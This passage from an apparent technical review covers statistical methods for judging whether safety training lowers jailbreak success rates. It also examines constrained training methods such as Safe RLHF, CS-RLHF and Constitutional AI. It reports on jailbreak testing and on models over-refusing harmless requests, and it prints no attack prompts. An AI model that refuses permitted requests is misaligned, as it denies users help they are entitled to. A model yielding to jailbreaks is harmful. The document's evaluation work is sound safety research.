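The exact McNemar test uses only the 20 requests whose outcome changed. If training had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of four or fewer heads in 20 tosses is 0.0059. Doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.012. The 95% interval for the fall also excludes zero with pairing, at about 4 to 20 points, but not without it, at about −1 to 25.

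Pairing helps because requests differ in difficulty. Some jailbreak both copies and others jailbreak neither, and an unpaired test counts that variation as noise. Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance whenever the same questions tend to be hard for both models, as they usually are for two copies of one base model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like this one, a study would need about 240 requests for each copy without pairing, and a little over 100 with it.

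The calculation needs the counts in the table's off-diagonal cells, which many studies leave out. Pratap and colleagues tested defences that wrap a model without retraining it. One of them lowered the ASR of Granite 4.1, an IBM model, from 56% to 49%, and an unpaired test gave a p-value of about 0.32. But both rates came from the same 100 prompts. If only seven prompts changed, all from success to failure, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.016. If 27 changed that way and 20 the other, it would give about 0.38. Both cases fit the reported percentages, so the percentages alone are not enough to tell which p-value is closer to the truth. Machado and colleagues criticised other papers but also used an unpaired test to compare results on the same requests.

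Overlapping intervals also do not show whether a fall is reliable, as the opening example illustrates. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) estimates that two monitors catch an extra 7.4% and 10.0% of attacks, with overlapping intervals. It did not compute an interval for the paired difference, so it correctly makes no claim that one monitor is better.

McNemar's test does not directly fit a study that collects several answers per prompt. Chen and colleagues averaged three answers for each prompt and applied a permutation test to the differences. The test randomly flips the sign of each prompt's difference many times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed one.

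### Many prompts from few requests

All of these calculations assume that requests are independent. In jailbreak test sets they often aren't, because researchers build many prompts from the same requests and templates. Chang and colleagues, for example, used 1,212 prompts built from 300 requests and 91 templates. If a model refuses a request in one template, it will probably refuse it in several others, so the extra prompts add less information than the same number of independent prompts would.

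The design effect measures the loss. For clusters of m prompts each,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. The design effect multiplies the variance, so its square root multiplies the standard error. Take 1,000 prompts made by putting 100 requests into ten templates each, with ρ at 0.5. Counting only the clustering by request, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 1,000 prompts carry as much information as 182 independent ones. At an ASR of 40%, the margin of error grows from 3 points to 7. For a fall between two copies, ρ is the correlation between the changes in a cluster. It can be high if training teaches the model to recognise a whole template at once.

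Miller reports that on an ordinary benchmark of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. That implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28. Jailbreak sets that translate each request into many languages have the same structure. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the ratio was 3.05, so the design effect was more than 9.

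A cluster bootstrap deals with this without a formula. With 100 requests in ten templates each, it works as follows:

1. Draw 100 requests at random from the 100, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all ten prompts for each request drawn, with the results from both copies of the model.
3. Compute the fall in ASR.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the falls.

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, a study of coding agents, Wynter (2026) gave a small model five attempts at each of 25 tasks, and it produced a repair in 26% of the 125 runs. Treating the runs as independent gave a Wilson interval of 19% to 34%, but a cluster bootstrap that resampled tasks gave a wider interval of 11% to 41%. Wynter also warns that a McNemar test on individual runs overstates significance because it treats them as independent, and uses a permutation test over tasks as the main test.

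The unit to resample depends on the claim. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions and keeps their paraphrases together, which suits a claim about new questions. A claim that training protects against new templates requires resampling templates. *Automating Deception* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2025) tested 1,000 conversations about illegal activities, all built on one five-message template. GPT-4o Mini failed in 33.5% of them, with a Wilson interval of 30.6% to 36.5%. This interval describes how the model handles new topics in that template. An interval for many-turn attacks in general can't be computed from this sample, because its only template is a single cluster.

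Test sets often use the same requests with different templates, as Chang and colleagues' does, so resampling only requests or only templates leaves out the variation from the other. Researchers can model both at once with generalized linear mixed models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, proposes these models for AI benchmarks.

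### Many comparisons

A study that tests five attacks on six models makes 30 comparisons. If the training does nothing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

Holm's correction limits the chance of any false positive across a set of comparisons. For 30 comparisons, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 30, the next with 0.05 ÷ 29 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either method to every comparison in the analysis, so users cannot correct only for the ones they want to report.

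Pratap and colleagues state that they did not correct for multiple comparisons across their 30 combinations of model and defence. Their largest fall, from 56% to 28%, has an unpaired p-value of about 0.00006 and would remain significant after Holm's correction. Their largest rise, from 24% to 38% on Microsoft's Phi-4, has an unpaired p-value of about 0.03 and would not. Chen and colleagues corrected across all their tests, and five effects remained significant. They attribute only one of those five to a single measured property of the image.

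No statistical correction can account for comparisons that a paper doesn't mention. If developers save ten checkpoints, each with a true ASR of 40%, and test each on a separate set of 100 requests, the lowest measured ASR will be about 32% on average. They can avoid this false gain by choosing a checkpoint on one set of requests and measuring its ASR on another. Results can also be selected from among variants of an attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting the ASR for every variant, along with the best, the average and the share of requests for which at least one variant succeeds. Reporting these figures before and after training would show whether the ASR fell against only one variant.

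### Significant and large are different things

With 20,000 independent requests for each copy, a fall in ASR from 40% to 39% is statistically significant, with an unpaired p-value of about 0.04, but would make almost no difference to an attacker. With ten requests, a fall from four successes to two halves the ASR, but the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.5 even if only those two requests changed. Because the p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, the interval for the fall is more useful. An interval of 4 to 20 points, as in the opening example, is good evidence that training helped, but the benefit could be small or large.

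A non-significant result is weak evidence of no effect if the study was small. Chen and colleagues estimate that their design, with 313 prompts and three answers to each, could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 to 10 points. Detecting a 6-point difference with 80% probability would take 830 prompts.

Their clearest result also shows that a small p-value doesn't establish the exact size of a fall. The attack surrounds a harmful request with generated scenes related to it. Replacing these with scenes from other requests lowered the ASR on one model by 12 points, with an interval of 6 to 17 and a p-value of 0.0001, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall. But the ASR itself differed by up to 18 points between their judge and one from another company, so the exact size of the fall depends on the judge.

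### What a claim about "language models" requires

Suppose researchers apply the same constraint to five base models, and the ASR falls by 30, 25, 5 and 20 points in four of them and rises by 2 points in the fifth. The average fall is 15.6 points. With 1,000 independent requests per model and a paired analysis, the 95% interval for that average would be roughly 14 to 17 points. This is a precise estimate, but only of the average fall in these five trained models.

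Generalizing to language models as a whole means treating the five falls as a sample of five. Their standard deviation is 13.6 points, so the standard error of the mean is 13.6 ÷ √5, or 6.1. With so few models, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, and the interval for the mean runs from about −1 to 32 points. More prompts would measure each fall more precisely but would not reduce the differences between models, such as the difference between falls of 30 and −2 points. With 20 models and the same average and spread, the interval would be about 9 to 22 points.

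Pratap and colleagues' results show the same problem with real data. One defence hides part of each prompt and has the model fill in the gaps. ASR fell by an average of 2.7 points across six models. It fell by 28 points on one model, rose by 12 on another and didn't change on the other four, which already refused everything without the defence. The 95% interval over models runs from a rise of about 11 points to a fall of about 17. This interval is rough because the formula assumes a bell-shaped distribution, and these six changes are far from that.

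Testing only the direction of the effect is still limited by the small sample. If the attack success rate falls in all five models, the smallest possible p-value from a two-sided permutation test over models is 2 ÷ 32, or 0.063. With six models, all showing a fall, the minimum is 0.031.

Treating models as a random sample is a generous assumption, because researchers usually pick models that are open, popular and small enough to train. Several may come from one developer and share training data, in which case they form a cluster, and five models may provide less evidence than five independent ones would. Messing's framework treats models as fixed because researchers choose them deliberately and usually do not seek to generalise to a population of models. This is legitimate, but researchers who do it have to limit their claims to the models they tested, in the conclusion as well as in the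 methods.

### A checklist for reading a reported fall

- How many separate requests did the researchers use, and how many answers did they collect for each?
- Did both copies face the same requests, and how many outcomes changed in each direction?
- Is there an interval for the fall itself, rather than one for each rate?
- How many prompts share a request or a template, and did the researchers resample whole clusters?
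- How many attacks, models, judges and checkpoints did they try, and did they report and correct for all of them?
- Did they train each copy more than once?
- Would the fall still matter if its true size were at the low end of the interval?
- If the claim is about language models in general, how wide is the interval over models?

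## Training with a limit on average harm, in theory and in experiment

A developer who wants a model to be both helpful and harmless can add the two goals into one score, but must then decide how much harm a given amount of help is worth. Capping average harm avoids that choice. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) brought this idea to language models from reinforcement learning, where it was already well established. Later methods mostly change how training measures harm or enforces the limit.

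### How Safe RLHF works

Safe RLHF starts by having annotators check each answer against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe or unsafe. They then rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed answer to a criminal request can rank higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

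A reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. It gives each answer a number, and training adjusts the numbers so that

P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win about 73% of comparisons. The cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, with higher scores for more harmful answers. It also learns from the safe and unsafe labels, which push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. Without the labels, the cost model could rank two answers by harm but not classify either as acceptable, so a limit would have no meaning.

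Dai and colleagues first write down the problem they would like to solve, which is to maximise the average reward while keeping the cost of every answer to every prompt at or below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they replace it with a limit on the average:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

E is the average over the training prompts and the model's own answers, and d is the harm limit. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

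To enforce the limit, they turn it into a penalty. The model maximises the Lagrangian

E[R] − λ × (E[C] − d)

where the multiplier λ sets the price of harm. Training alternates between improving the model at the current price and changing the price:

ln λ (new) = ln λ (old) + α × λ (old) × (average cost − d)

λ rises when the average cost is above the limit, which penalizes harm more heavily, and falls when the average cost is below it, which gives helpfulness more weight. The second round started with λ at 0.5 and the step size α at 0.04, so an average cost two points above the limit would have raised λ to about 0.52.

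The last ingredient is a penalty on drift from the reference model, which stops the model from finding strange text that happens to score well. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes it as a term subtracted from the reward, but Safe RLHF charges half of it to the reward and half to the cost. With D for the drift and β for its weight, the quantity that training maximises is

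[(R − βD/2) − λ(C + βD/2)] ÷ (1 + λ) = (R − λC) ÷ (1 + λ) − βD/2

The drift penalty therefore keeps the same weight however high the price of harm goes.

### What the original experiment found

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model that readily gave harmful answers. On their evaluation prompts, human annotators labelled 53.08% of its answers harmful before training and 2.45% afterwards. The starting model had no comparable safety training, so the drop reflects the effect of safety training as a whole. From the second round on, the researchers also attacked the latest model and added the prompts that worked to the training data. The evaluation set mixed a held-out tenth of those prompts with prompts from other collections, so the 2.45% is not a jailbreak success rate for any particular attack.

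Their comparison with fixed weights comes closer to isolating the effect of the harm limit. They trained further models on R − νC, which combines the same two scores without a limit, using seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged those models worse than Safe RLHF on the two goals combined.

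In theory, the right fixed weight on harm should work as well as a limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) sets out the conditions for this, mainly that some model's average harm is strictly below the limit. Under those conditions, the penalised and constrained problems have the same solution at some value of the weight, λ, and training with a limit is a way to find that value. Safe RLHF outperformed seven fixed weights, which could mean that adjusting the weight during training helps in practice, or only that the best fixed weight lay between the ones the researchers tried.

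### Why a limit on the average does not bind the worst prompt

Suppose harmful answers cost 1, all others cost 0, and the harm limit is 2%. Jailbreaks make up 1% of the training prompts, and every one of them succeeds. The model also fails on 1% of ordinary prompts. Its average cost is

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% = 1.99%

The limit holds, and the jailbreak success rate is 100%.

The problem is worse when harm scores can go below zero, because a very safe answer can then offset a harmful one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, a model gives two answers with harm scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which is below a limit of zero, although the second answer is unsafe. In an experiment, they also took a model that met the limit while nearly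 half of its answers were unsafe, and trained it further with the average limit. It stayed about as unsafe as before because it already met the limit.

Their remedy is to penalise each answer's excess over zero:

E[R] − λ × E[max(C, 0)]

Under this penalty, a cost of −10 counts as zero, so it cannot offset a positive cost from another answer. In the experiment with the model that already met the average limit, the penalty reduced the number of unsafe answers in the training batches. However, it covers only the prompts in the training data, and an attacker can write a different one.

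The mathematics also suggests why a price on harm does less against jailbreaks than against plain requests. Li and colleagues give the solution of the penalised problem for a fixed λ, assuming that training can set the probability of every answer freely. With one reward and one cost, it is

new probability of an answer ∝ (reference model's probability) × exp[(R − λC) ÷ β]

Now sort the possible answers to a harmful request into refusals and harmful help. If answers of each kind all score alike, training multiplies the odds of harmful help by exp[(ΔR − λΔC) ÷ β], where ΔR and ΔC are the extra reward and extra cost of helping. Suppose the exponent is −2, which multiplies the odds by 0.135. A plain request that the reference model helps with half of the time drops to 12%. A jailbreak that gets help 99% of the time only drops to 93%, and bringing it down to 1% would take an exponent of about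 −9.2. If the disguise also hides the harm from the cost model, ΔC is close to zero, and training makes the harmful answer more likely whenever the reward model finds it more helpful. (A real network shares its weights between prompts, so learning to refuse one request can carry over to others. The formula leaves this out.)

Researchers can also change the reference model's probabilities, which appear in the formula. When computing the drift penalty, *Mission Impossible* (2024) adds a safety prefix only to harmful prompts, so training keeps the model close to a more cautious version of the reference. Compared with ordinary DPO, this lowered the success rate of every attack tested. The average ASR, over ten kinds of attack and plain requests, fell to 36.95% on one benchmark and 20.89% on another. Adding the prefix to every prompt made the model less safe. This method has no harm limit, but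 it is one of the few variations on the objective that researchers have tested against real jailbreaks.

Other successors to Safe RLHF strengthen the limit in ways that matter less for jailbreaks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) tests the trained model on held-out data and releases it only if it meets the limit with high probability. This protects against a model that met the limit by luck, but a model can pass the test on typical prompts and still fail on rare ones. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, a method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores, which in principle can rule out a few terrible answers that a good average would hide.

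Li and colleagues point out that the usual guarantees for methods like Safe RLHF apply to an average over all the models that training passes through, whereas developers release the last one. During training, the model and the penalty for harm can oscillate. A high penalty makes the model more cautious, the penalty then falls, the model becomes less cautious, and so on. In the simplest mathematical version, each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + a²), where a depends on the step size. With a at 0.1, the distance grows by about 64% in 100 steps, even though the path circles the solution. Li and colleagues prove that the last model approaches the solution if each update includes a prediction of the next one. For real networks, they prove only that it gets close to the solution.

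### The fixed penalty and its theorem

Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF), the method of Pandit and colleagues, does away with the moving price. It maximises

E[R] − λ × max(E[C] − d, 0)

with λ fixed in advance. A model within the limit pays nothing, and a model over the limit pays λ for each unit of excess. The formula resembles Peng and colleagues' penalty, but the order of the two operations is different. CS-RLHF averages first and then cuts off at zero, so the pair of answers with costs of −10 and 5 would incur no penalty at a limit of zero. Pandit and colleagues criticise Safe RLHF for guaranteeing safety only on average, but they acknowledge that their own objective is also an average. (In practice they compute the penalty on small batches of answers, which is somewhat stricter, because a bad batch can't be offset by a good one.)

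Their theorem assumes that rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. They conclude that if λ is at least R_max ÷ ε, the best model under the penalty earns at least as much reward as the best model within the limit, and exceeds the limit by at most ε.

The proof compares the best model within the limit (the compliant model) with the best model under the penalty (the penalised model). The compliant model incurs no penalty, so its penalised score equals its reward. The penalised model has the highest score by definition, and its reward is at least as high as its score, so its reward is at least the compliant model's. If the penalised model exceeded the limit by more than ε, its score would be below R_max − λε, which is zero or less. The proof assumes the compliant model's score is at least zero, so this would contradict the penalised model having the highest score.

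The last step does not follow from the assumptions. If rewards can be negative, the compliant model's score can be as low as −R_max. To get the contradiction, λ has to satisfy R_max − λε ≤ −R_max, which means

λ ≥ 2R_max ÷ ε

A small example shows that the factor of two is necessary. Let R_max be 1, ε be 0.05 and λ be 20, as the original theorem allows. Suppose one model has a reward of −1 and average harm exactly at the limit, and a second has a reward of 1 and average harm 0.09 above the limit. After the penalty, the first model scores −1 and the second scores 1 − 20 × 0.09 = −0.8. The second model therefore scores higher, even though it exceeds the limit by nearly twice ε. Doubling λ to 40 lowers its score to −2.6, so the first model then scores higher.

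This error is easy to repair, and the theorem is still sound for rewards between 0 and R_max. A bigger difficulty is that the theorem guarantees little about the models Pandit and colleagues trained. They used λ = 20, which they did not base on R_max, and clipped scores at 50. If rewards can reach 50 in either direction, the corrected theorem limits the excess to 2 × 50 ÷ 20 = 5, which is no restriction because their cost model's scores only run from 0 to 1. The theorem also describes the best possible model under the penalty, which training is not guaranteed to find.

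The harm limit is unclear. The settings list a threshold of −0.4 or −0.5, which no model could meet because costs are never negative. If that threshold is taken literally, the penalty would never switch off, and CS-RLHF would amount to a fixed trade-off between reward and 20 times the cost. The minus sign may come from Safe RLHF, whose formula adds its threshold to the cost. In that case the limit is 0.4 or 0.5, and nearly half of the answers could receive the worst possible score without triggering the penalty.

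Choosing λ still involves a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, which the limit was supposed to settle. When Pandit and colleagues let λ vary between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts were still unsafe according to their cost model. When they fixed λ at 30, every answer fell in the safe range, but helpfulness dropped sharply.

### A different measure of harm

CS-RLHF also replaces the cost model. Pandit and colleagues trained the new one by fine-tuning the upper layers of Llama 2 7B Chat on 2,500 prompts and answers, labelled safe or unsafe rather than ranked. The training data include jailbreaks and harmless answers that contain alarming words. An answer counts as unsafe if it could help someone do harm, whatever the user's apparent purpose.

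They argue that rankings damage Safe RLHF's cost model. A prompt with k answers has k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels and push a safe answer into the unsafe range just because another answer was safer. In their worked example, a very safe answer has a cost of −0.9, and with about five answers, a slightly less safe one ends up with an unsafe cost of 0.1. However, Dai and colleagues' training formula uses both answers' labels in every comparison. If the example counts the less safe answer's label once per comparison, that answer's cost settles at −0.45, well within the safe range.

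The practical evidence for the new cost model is better. After training on Safe RLHF's training data, it correctly classified 97.0% of 1,000 examples from the matching test data. The Safe RLHF cost model classified 57.8% correctly, because it flagged 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe. But Dai and colleagues reported accuracies between 84.5% and 95.6% for their cost models. A different version of the model, or a different scale or threshold for its scores, might explain the gap. If Pandit and colleagues ran the older cost model in a way that made it worse, the Safe RLHF models they trained with it would be an unfairly weak baseline.

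### From 86 unsafe answers to 17

In their main external test, Pandit and colleagues gave 200 prompts from JailbreakBench to a Safe RLHF model and a CS-RLHF model, with one answer per prompt. Human evaluators judged 86 of the Safe RLHF answers unsafe (43.0%) and 17 of the CS-RLHF answers (8.5%), a reduction of 34.5 percentage points, or 80%. An unpaired 95% interval for the difference runs from about 27 to 42 points, so chance in the choice of prompts or answers does not plausibly explain it. The CS-RLHF model gave fewer unsafe answers in nine of the ten categories, with the largest difference in malware and hacking (2 of 20, compared with 12 of 20 for Safe RLHF). In the tenth category, economic harm, each model gave two unsafe answers.

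Pandit and colleagues call all 200 prompts "jailbreak prompts", but half of them are probably harmless. *JailbreakBench* (2024) describes 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on the same topics, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* lists the harmful ones as ten categories of ten. Pandit and colleagues had 20 prompts in each of the ten categories, which is consistent with using both sets. If they did, at least three of the Safe RLHF model's failures were answers to benign requests, because it failed on 12 prompts about malware and 11 about fraud, and each category has only ten harmful requests. JailbreakBench's designers acknowledge that some of the benign requests are borderline. Including the benign requests would also make the fall in failures look smaller. If nearly all the other failures were on harmful requests, the failure rates on those would be about 83% and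 17%, a fall of about 66 points instead of 34.5.

The harmful prompts in this set are also plain requests, which JailbreakBench supplies as goals for attacks, without role-play, suffixes or any other disguise. CS-RLHF refused many more of these requests than Safe RLHF did, but the test did not measure how either model responds to jailbreak attempts.

Pandit and colleagues also tried disguised requests in other tests, but the evidence from these is weaker. On 120 unseen prompts of their own, which they describe as jailbreaks, the CS-RLHF cost model rated 98 of the Safe RLHF answers unsafe and 14 of the CS-RLHF answers. The same cost model had guided CS-RLHF's training, and a model trained to get low scores from a judge will tend to get them even where the judge is wrong. They also ran five many-turn conversations, in which Safe RLHF failed three times and CS-RLHF twice, a difference too small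 to be evidence either way.

### The objective or the cost model?

CS-RLHF changes both the objective and the cost model, so Pandit and colleagues trained models with all four combinations of the old and new versions and tested them on the same 200 JailbreakBench prompts. They used human evaluators and WildGuard, a safety classifier from another research group, to assess the responses.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe (human evaluators) | Safe and helpful (human evaluators) | Safe (WildGuard) |
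|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving price | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Moving price | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The fixed penalty adds 10.5 points of safe answers with the old cost model and 20.5 with the new one. The new cost model adds 14.0 points with the varying penalty and 24.0 with the fixed one. Averaging the two figures for each change attributes 15.5 points of the 34.5-point gain to the fixed penalty and 19.0 to the new cost model. A similar experiment on the researchers' own prompts gave 64.0%, 70.3%, 75.3% and 93.6% in the same order, and the cost model again accounted for a somewhat larger share of the gain. More than half of the improvement therefore seems to come from measuring harm better rather than from changing how the limit is enforced.

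The benefit of the two changes together appears to be 10 points larger than the sum of their separate effects, but the unpaired interval for that extra gain runs from about −2 to 22, so it may be due to chance. The smallest of the four effects, 10.5 points, also has a wide interval, from about 1 to 20, and is close to the 9-point gap that Fraser and colleagues saw when they changed only the training seed. WildGuard's ratings were consistent with those of the human evaluators, so the overall result is unlikely to depend on lenient human judges.

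The rows labeled "Objective" in this table also differ in more than whether the multiplier λ is fixed or adjusted during training. CS-RLHF fixes λ at 20, while Safe RLHF started its rounds with λ at 0.5 or 1 and adjusted it from there. The cost scales differ too, since the old cost model's scores have no upper limit and the new one's stop at 1. A multiplier near 1 therefore puts little pressure on a model trained with the new cost model, which may explain some of the gap between the last two rows. To test the form of the penalty by itself, researchers would need to compare the two objectives at the same average multiplier.

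A more basic limitation is that all four models were trained under a harm limit. The 34.5-point fall, from 43.0% to 8.5%, shows that one constrained method works better than another, but it does not measure the effect of having a constraint.

### The comparison with SACPO

Pandit and colleagues also compared CS-RLHF with SACPO (stepwise alignment for constrained language model policy optimization), which solves the constrained problem by running DPO in stages, without reinforcement learning. The best model's probabilities come from multiplying the reference model's probabilities by exp(R ÷ β) and exp(−λC ÷ β), so training can apply one factor and then the other.

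Human evaluators compared answers from CS-RLHF and SACPO to 1,172 prompts from the researchers' test set, including some jailbreaks. For harmlessness, they preferred CS-RLHF on 554 prompts and SACPO on 509, with 109 ties. This difference is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.18). SACPO gave 922 safe answers and CS-RLHF gave 919. For helpfulness, CS-RLHF won 695 comparisons to SACPO's 461, a lead much too large to be due to chance.

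Against Safe RLHF, by contrast, CS-RLHF won on harmlessness by 677 to 455, a clearly significant difference. SACPO, which enforces the limit in stages and uses neither CS-RLHF's cost model nor its penalty, was about as safe as CS-RLHF on the same prompts. This fits the suspicion that the Safe RLHF baseline was weak, though SACPO could also be a better method. Either way, the theorem about the fixed penalty has not led to measurably safer models than the best alternative in the comparison.

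### Constrained and unconstrained preference training

SafeDPO is a small modification of ordinary DPO, so it allows a more direct test of whether a safety constraint helps. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, describe three changes. If people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, SafeDPO reverses the preference. If both answers are unsafe, it discards the pair. If only the preferred answer is safe, it requires a wider gap between the two answers' probabilities. The method derives from the same constrained problem as Safe RLHF but trains without a reward model, cost model or multiplier.

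Cherednichenko and Klypa took base models from eight families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and gave them the same instruction training. They then applied DPO, SafeDPO and other methods to one public set of safety preferences, and measured the attack success rate on malicious requests from four benchmarks, including HarmBench and AdvBench. Models trained with either SafeDPO or DPO had very low attack success rates, but they also refused more harmless requests and gave lower-quality answers than before preference training.

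With similar data and starting models, the constrained method had no clear safety advantage over the unconstrained one. The choice of data may explain this, because SafeDPO has little to reverse or discard if the preferences already favour the safer answer in most pairs. A harm limit should make more difference when people favour helpfulness at the expense of safety, as they could in the data Dai and colleagues designed Safe RLHF for. When those researchers relabelled their first-round answers with a single overall preference and used ordinary RLHF, helpfulness improved a good deal, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

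Cherednichenko and Klypa's own method, Suan, has no harm limit. It combines a preference term, which gives less weight to pairs that the model already gets right, with a direct penalty on drift from the reference model. Suan came close to DPO's low jailbreak success rates, with less over-refusal and better answers. They tuned Suan's settings but used published defaults for the other methods, which may have favoured Suan.

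They also varied the setting meant to control drift, but it did not control drift predictably in SafeDPO or DPO. At the lowest value, DPO's answers on Llama 3.1 deteriorated so badly that its ASR was no longer a useful measure of safety, because a model that can barely write a coherent answer gives an attacker little help.

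## Training models to follow written rules

A harm limit reduces a developer's idea of safety to one number. Written rules can be more specific, telling a model to refuse requests for criminal advice, to answer questions about crime prevention, and not to lecture the user in either case. But training works on examples and scores, so developers first have to turn the rules into one or the other. Their methods differ in how much of the rules the model learns.

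### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, described the method that Anthropic developed. They began with a model trained only to be helpful, which readily answered harmful requests, and used it to write safer training data:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply.
2. It receives one of 16 written principles, chosen at random, and criticises its own answer in that light.
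3. It rewrites the answer to meet the criticism.
4. The cycle repeats with newly drawn principles, giving four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model estimates which one better fits a randomly chosen principle. These estimates replace human judgements of harmlessness in training the preference model, but people still judge helpfulness. The final model learns from the results of applying the principles but never receives their text.

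Bai and colleagues compared models using Elo scores, which rank models by how often they win, rather than an ASR. Crowdworkers tried to bait two models at a time and chose the better reply. At a given level of helpfulness, the constitutional models scored as less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels. However, the researchers had told crowdworkers to prefer a reasoned objection to an evasive refusal when both were harmless. The models trained on human labels had learned from older data that probably rewarded evasion, so some of the gap may reflect style rather than weaker resistance.

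Anthropic's largest models in this experiment had 52 billion parameters, and a smaller model may be worse at critiquing its own answers. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the method on Llama 3-8B. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. Zhang added about 10,000 self-revised answers and then applied DPO to 5,000 pairs, with GPT-4o choosing the less harmful answer in each. ASR on HEx-PHI, a set of plain harmful requests, fell from 71% to 42% (a relative fall of 41%), as scored by a judge Zhang does not name. The abstract reports this fall on a different benchmark, MT-Bench.

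Helpfulness on MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations, fell about 10%, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of the loss came in the second turn. The final model also tended to end its answers by repeating the same pleasantries, which Zhang traced to repeated emojis in the model's own revisions. Since the baseline had no safety training, the 29-point fall is weak evidence of the effect of the principles in particular.

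Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, found that model families differed at the self-criticism step. They suppressed the internal direction that drives refusals in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, then asked each model to answer 90 plain harmful requests, criticise its answers and rewrite them. They did no training, so the experiment shows only what kind of training data each model could write for itself. The two Llama-based models removed the most harm. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B often failed to notice any, and some critiques suggested improvements to a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 had a different weakness. It would spot the problem and add a warning but leave the harmful content in place.

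The difference between the model families may be partly a side effect of suppressing refusals, which lowered Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgement from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, but lowered Llama 3.1's by less than a point. Qwen might be a better critic without that drop.

### Rules as part of the reward

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves most of the judgement to the model that applies it. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, instead broke OpenAI's policies into small true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "refuses", "complies" or "criticises the user". A grader model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and training adds these estimates to the ordinary helpfulness score:

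total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The researchers fit the weights w on sample answers, so that a good refusal of a harmful request outranks a preachy one, and a preachy one outranks the forbidden content. For each pair, the fitting procedure minimises

max(0, 1 + reward of the worse answer − reward of the better answer)

which reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. Suppose a harmful answer has a helpfulness score of 3 and a refusal has a score of 1. With a weight of 2 on "refuses" and −3 on "complies", the totals become 0 for the harmful answer and 3 for the refusal. The rules therefore set a price on bad behaviour, much as the multiplier does in Safe RLHF. They do not forbid it outright, and the price applies only if the grader recognises the behaviour.

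Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a large model: one trained without safety data, one trained on 6,700 safety-related conversations with human ratings, and one trained on the same conversations with rule-based rewards.

| Training | Unsafe answers to harmful requests (Llama Guard) | Over-refusal (human evaluators) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 14.3% | 1.9% |
| Human safety ratings | 1.2% | 15.3% |
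| Rule-based rewards | 4.8% | 3.0% |

The harmful requests came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, so these figures don't measure the success rate of any particular jailbreak. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, is a more independent judge than the rule-based grader, because the rule-based grader's errors could also have shaped the training. The fall with rule-based rewards was much larger when measured by the rule-based grader, from 30.7% to 4.0%.

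The model trained on human ratings was safer than the one trained on rules, but it refused about five times as many harmless requests. The human raters also followed detailed written guidelines, so the comparison is between two ways of training a model on written rules and can't show what would happen without any.

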